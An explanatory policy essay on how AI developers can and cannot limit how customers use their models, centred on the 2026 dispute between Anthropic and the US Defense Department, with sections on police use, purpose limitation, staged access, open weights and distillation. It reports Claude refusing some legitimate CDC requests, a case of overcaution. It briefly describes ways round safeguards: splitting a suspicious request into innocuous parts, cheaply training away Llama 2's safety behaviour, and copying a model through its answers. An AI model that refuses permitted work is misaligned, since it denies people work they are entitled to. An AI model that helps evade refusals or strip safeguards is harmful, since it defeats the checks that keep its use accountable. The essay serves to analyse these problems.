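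Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor, expects police to put all their data into a model, ask for the most likely suspect and then work backwards to check the answer. Ferguson told Stateline that investigators have never started with an answer before, but an anonymous tip also gives police a name first. The bigger change would be that police could get a name for any offence, however minor, at almost no cost.

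Mark43 lets each agency choose which AI features to switch on and who can use them, and it keeps audit logs. These controls help a police chief restrict the assistant, but do little if the chief doesn't want to. California and Utah have passed laws requiring disclosure and accuracy safeguards for AI-written police reports, but these laws leave police free to decide what else to use a model for.

### Purpose limitation for models

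Purpose limitation in European law covers only personal data, so it may not cover a model trained on that data. Suppose a hospital records patients' voices for research and trains a model to detect depression from speech. If nobody can identify the patients from the model, data protection law may not govern it. The hospital could then sell the model to an insurer or an employer, who could use it on people who were never patients there.

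Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, propose to close this gap in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*. They would require anyone who trains a model to define its purpose and would restrict its use to that purpose. Their examples of harmful reuse include insurance risk scoring and the automated screening of job applicants. They argue that whoever holds a trained model has power over people whose data it never contained, so the rules should apply to the model as well as the data. Their proposal goes further than the EU AI Act, which imposes extra duties for some changes of purpose but does not generally forbid them.

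The proposal suits the hospital's model, which does one thing, but it is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. A narrow stated purpose would forbid most of what the developer's customers do, while a broad one, such as "assisting with text", would restrict nothing. The rule could instead apply to products built on the model. A company that sells a report-writing assistant to police can say what the assistant is for, even if the developer of the underlying model can't do the same for the model.

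A strict rule would also block useful changes. A model trained to find one disease in scans may be a good starting point for detecting another, and training a new one from scratch would waste money and require more patient data. Regulators could borrow the compatibility test from data protection law and allow closely related uses, though people would then argue again about what counts as related.

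To enforce agreed uses, a regulator would need to know what purpose the developer had declared and what customers were really doing. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose national registers in which developers would describe a model's functions and how they monitor it after release. The regulator would then know the declared purpose. But the register would involve no licensing, and a developer's description of its monitoring doesn't help if the developer can't see what customers do.

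### What a developer can see

Evidence on this question is unusually good for one customer, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department spent much of 2026 in court against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Claude ran on the department's systems, based largely on evidence the government did not dispute.

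| Means of control | When the developer runs the model | On the Defense Department's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer can check use against it | A contractual promise that the developer can't check |
| Customer vetting | The developer knows who holds the account | The developer knows the department or contractor, but can't see its requests |
| Trained refusals | The model can decline a request | The model can still decline, but the developer doesn't see it |
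| Classifiers and monitoring | Software can flag some requests and stop them | Software records risk scores that the developer can't read, and can't stop anything |
| Withdrawal of service | The developer can close the account | The developer can't shut down a model it has delivered |

A usage policy lists what customers may not do. Anthropic gave the department a looser policy than it gave commercial customers. By January 2026, that policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Developers can also loosen their policies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025.

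Vetting establishes who a customer is, which is useful against criminals but reveals little about what the customer wants the tool for. Buford's school police would have passed any check on whether they were a real police force. In the Defense Department's case, the government also vetted the supplier and took 18 months to clear Anthropic for classified work.

The number of vetted users can also grow. The department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security users, in March 2025. That August, Anthropic and the government's purchasing agency announced a deal to offer it to all three branches of government. The deal widened access lawfully, but it was not clearly a case of downward migration, because Congress and civilian agencies are in many ways easier to scrutinise than an intelligence service.

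Refusals come from training, so they stay with a model wherever it runs, and they are the only control in the table that can stop a request on a customer's own systems. However, a model has to judge a request mainly from its wording. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which presumably had good reasons for them. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A user can also avoid a refusal by splitting a suspicious task into ordinary ones, for example by asking for a car's sightings first and its most common overnight location later.

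Classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse, need to see the text, and so do human reviewers. *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (d'Aliberti, Gronberg and Kovba, 2023) explains that a hosted model such as ChatGPT has to receive prompts in readable form to answer them, so the company that runs it can read them. A police force might reasonably object to this, because its prompts could contain victims' names and details of live investigations.

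One remedy is a trusted execution environment, an isolated computing space whose hardware prevents outsiders from seeing or changing what happens inside. It would protect the victims' names, but it would also stop the developer from noticing that half the searches were about school places. The same hardware can prove which program is running, so in principle the environment could prove that an agreed classifier was checking every request, while releasing only monthly totals by type of use. Police and the developer would still have to agree on who received those totals and what to do if they looked wrong.

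A developer can withdraw service over a breach only if it finds out about the breach. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Although Microsoft hosted the data, it said it had not looked at it and had relied on the newspaper's reporting and its own business records.

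Anthropic had less leverage over the Defense Department. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change or switch off a model after delivering it. It could decline to supply the next model, but the department would then have had an ageing model with no limits it had to obey.

### Anthropic's two limits

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department began discussing the use of Claude on a new department-wide platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a term that allowed the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

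Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two bans. He said Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. Anthropic defended the surveillance ban by arguing that AI had made practices possible that existing law was not written to address.

The department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier having the power to rule out a lawful use. Emil Michael, the official who led the talks, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael took it to mean that the military would need a company's approval during an operation.

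On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. On 24 February, he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept it. If Anthropic refused, the department would either label the company a supply chain risk, which treated Claude as a danger to national security, or consider treating Claude as essential and using the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government.

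Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department issued the formal designation in early March and gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process. The law in Lin's case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

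In the earlier *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin wrote that who should decide on safe uses was a public policy question outside the case, and that everyone agreed the department could switch to a supplier that allowed all lawful uses. The judge did not rule that the department had to accept Anthropic's limits.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on the other law, upholding the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. Judge Katsas reasoned for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

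This fear makes little sense for a model already in use, because a delivered model can't change by itself and Anthropic can't reach it. It makes more sense for the next model, because Anthropic would decide how to train it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines". But the department and its cloud providers test every new model before they approve it, which ought to reveal many unwanted refusals.

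The majority's reasoning leaves developers with no easy way to hold customers to agreed uses on classified systems. A customer can easily see a contract term, but the developer cannot enforce it on such a system. Developers can train a model to refuse prohibited uses even there, but the court accepted that the possibility of a trained refusal could justify excluding the supplier.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s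 Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

The department had used Claude to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven, but by early October it had already switched to other models, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). It had aimed to finish the switch by the end of August but took longer because Claude was built into several systems, 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Anthropic kept its two limits, but they no longer restrict the department, and a win in court would not change that unless the department started using Claude again.

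### What rivals accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. According to a leaked memo by Amodei, OpenAI and the department said they had agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater", but he was not neutral, because he headed a rival company that had just lost the business.

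A safety layer could in principle do more than a contract, because it can block a request. Its effect depends on who decides what it blocks and whether the department can have it removed.

The department has since expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Hegseth's January order covers every contract for AI services, so these companies have presumably accepted "any lawful use" in some form. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials have also begun deploying advanced models tuned for military use. Tuning can change what a model refuses, so if the customer directed it, the developer would lose another of its controls.

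Competition therefore weakened Anthropic's limits more than any court did. But restraint can also attract customers. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, when the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it cited a press report that Anthropic's refusal had brought the company downloads, trust and business deals. The court also acknowledged that Anthropic might suffer significant losses. In the California case, the company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

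### Should companies set the limits?

The government's main argument is about democracy. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over how the military lawfully uses a tool it depends on.

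There are good reasons for this view. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A company that can forbid mass surveillance can also forbid something the public wants, and its next chief executive may have different principles. Officers need to know before an operation whether a tool will work during it. Amodei accepted part of the argument, saying publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

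The simplest reply is that a company may choose what it sells. The department was free to buy elsewhere, and did.

A better reply is that a use can be lawful without elected representatives having approved it. Much of what police do with new technology is lawful because no legislature has considered it. Nobody has shown that Buford's school residency searches broke the law, and a model supplied for "all lawful uses" could help with them. If a developer accepts that term, its customer can use every gap in the law until a legislature closes it, which can take years, as it did with phone trackers in Maryland.

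Anthropic's argument about reliability is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A developer knows better than most customers how its model fails, so its warning that the model might select the wrong target is worth taking seriously. Better technology would remove that objection, but it would make mass surveillance more worrying, because a model that watched everyone accurately would be more powerful than one that made mistakes.

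A law is better than a contract for setting a lasting limit, because it binds every supplier and doesn't depend on one company's willingness to lose a customer. A contract can still help where no such law exists. It also forces a customer who wants a forbidden use to ask for it. In this dispute, the request led to a public argument about domestic surveillance that might not have happened otherwise.

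The Defense Department was also the hardest customer to hold to a limit. It ran the model on its own systems, had several other suppliers and could threaten the company's wider business. A town police department can't invoke the Defense Production Act, and usually buys an assistant that runs on a company's servers. Microsoft, for example, has barred US police from using its OpenAI service for facial recognition since 2024. Contract limits may therefore work best on small, local users, where downward migration usually ends. But developers may not bother to check such small accounts, especially when another company has resold the model.

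### Selected users first

Developers can also stage access to a new capability, releasing it first to vetted users and later to wider groups. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected users its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help both defenders and attackers, so giving defenders early access lets them fix flaws before attackers can use such a model to find them.

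Anthropic briefed senior officials before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos, and later extended access to government partners. Around mid-April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies. At the time, the government was defending its ban on Anthropic in court. The number of official users can evidently grow within weeks, even during a legal dispute with the developer.

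How long a head start lasts depends on when others can get something similar. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Three earlier releases show how quickly something similar can become available.

| Model | First, limited release | Wider release | Comparable open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | February 2019, smallest version only | November 2019, full version | August 2019, a copy by two recent graduates |
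| Meta's LLaMA | February 2023, to approved researchers | March 2023, through a leak | The leaked weights themselves |
| OpenAI's o1 | September 2024, a preview for paying users | December 2024, full version | January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 |

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. Others had built a copy about six months later, before OpenAI released the full model. Meta vetted LLaMA's users, but about a week later a leak gave people access without vetting. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests about four months after OpenAI previewed it.

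These cases are too few to predict how long the next gap will be, and they are well known partly because the gaps were short. A few months can be enough to fix a known software flaw but is far too short for a legislature to decide what police may do with a new kind of analysis, so staged access suits cybersecurity much better than surveillance.

### After the weights are public

Open-weight models often come with licences that forbid certain uses. A licence can deter a police department or a large company, which have lawyers and can be sued. It does little to deter anyone else, because the developer doesn't know who has downloaded the model, has no account to close and can't recall the copies.

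Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military uses. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said this was unauthorised, but had no way to stop it. A few days later, Meta announced an exception to the ban for US national security agencies and their contractors.

A model's refusals are also less reliable once its weights are published, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from a Llama 2 model for less than $200.

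An open-weight model also has advantages for a small agency. The agency can keep victims' records on its own computers, and no supplier can read its prompts, raise the price or cut off its access. But it then answers only to whatever rules its government has made, because no outside company has even a contractual right to object.

### Copying a model through its answers

A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose some control through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs. Someone sends the stronger model a large number of questions and saves the answers. They then adjust a weaker model until it gives those answers a high probability. For a question x and an answer made up of words y₁ to yₙ, the training reduces

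L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the weaker model gives to each next word. The copier never needs to see the stronger model's weights.

In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA, a weaker model, on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600. In a small blind comparison, people liked the result about as much as OpenAI's original. Later research found that such copies often imitate a model's style much better than its knowledge or reasoning, so a cheap copy can look more capable than it is. More examples and a stronger starting model narrow the gap.

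Developers' terms often forbid customers from using a model's answers to train a competing model. Those terms bind the customer who collected the answers, but they are hard to enforce against someone who later downloads the resulting copy. The copy also lacks the original's classifiers and monitoring, though it may learn some refusals from the answers unless the copier deletes them first.

Staged access makes distillation harder, because fewer people can question the model and the developer knows who they are. A developer that runs the model itself can also look for customers who send huge numbers of varied questions. When the model runs on a customer's own systems, as Claude does at the Defense Department, the developer can't see the questions and loses that warning.
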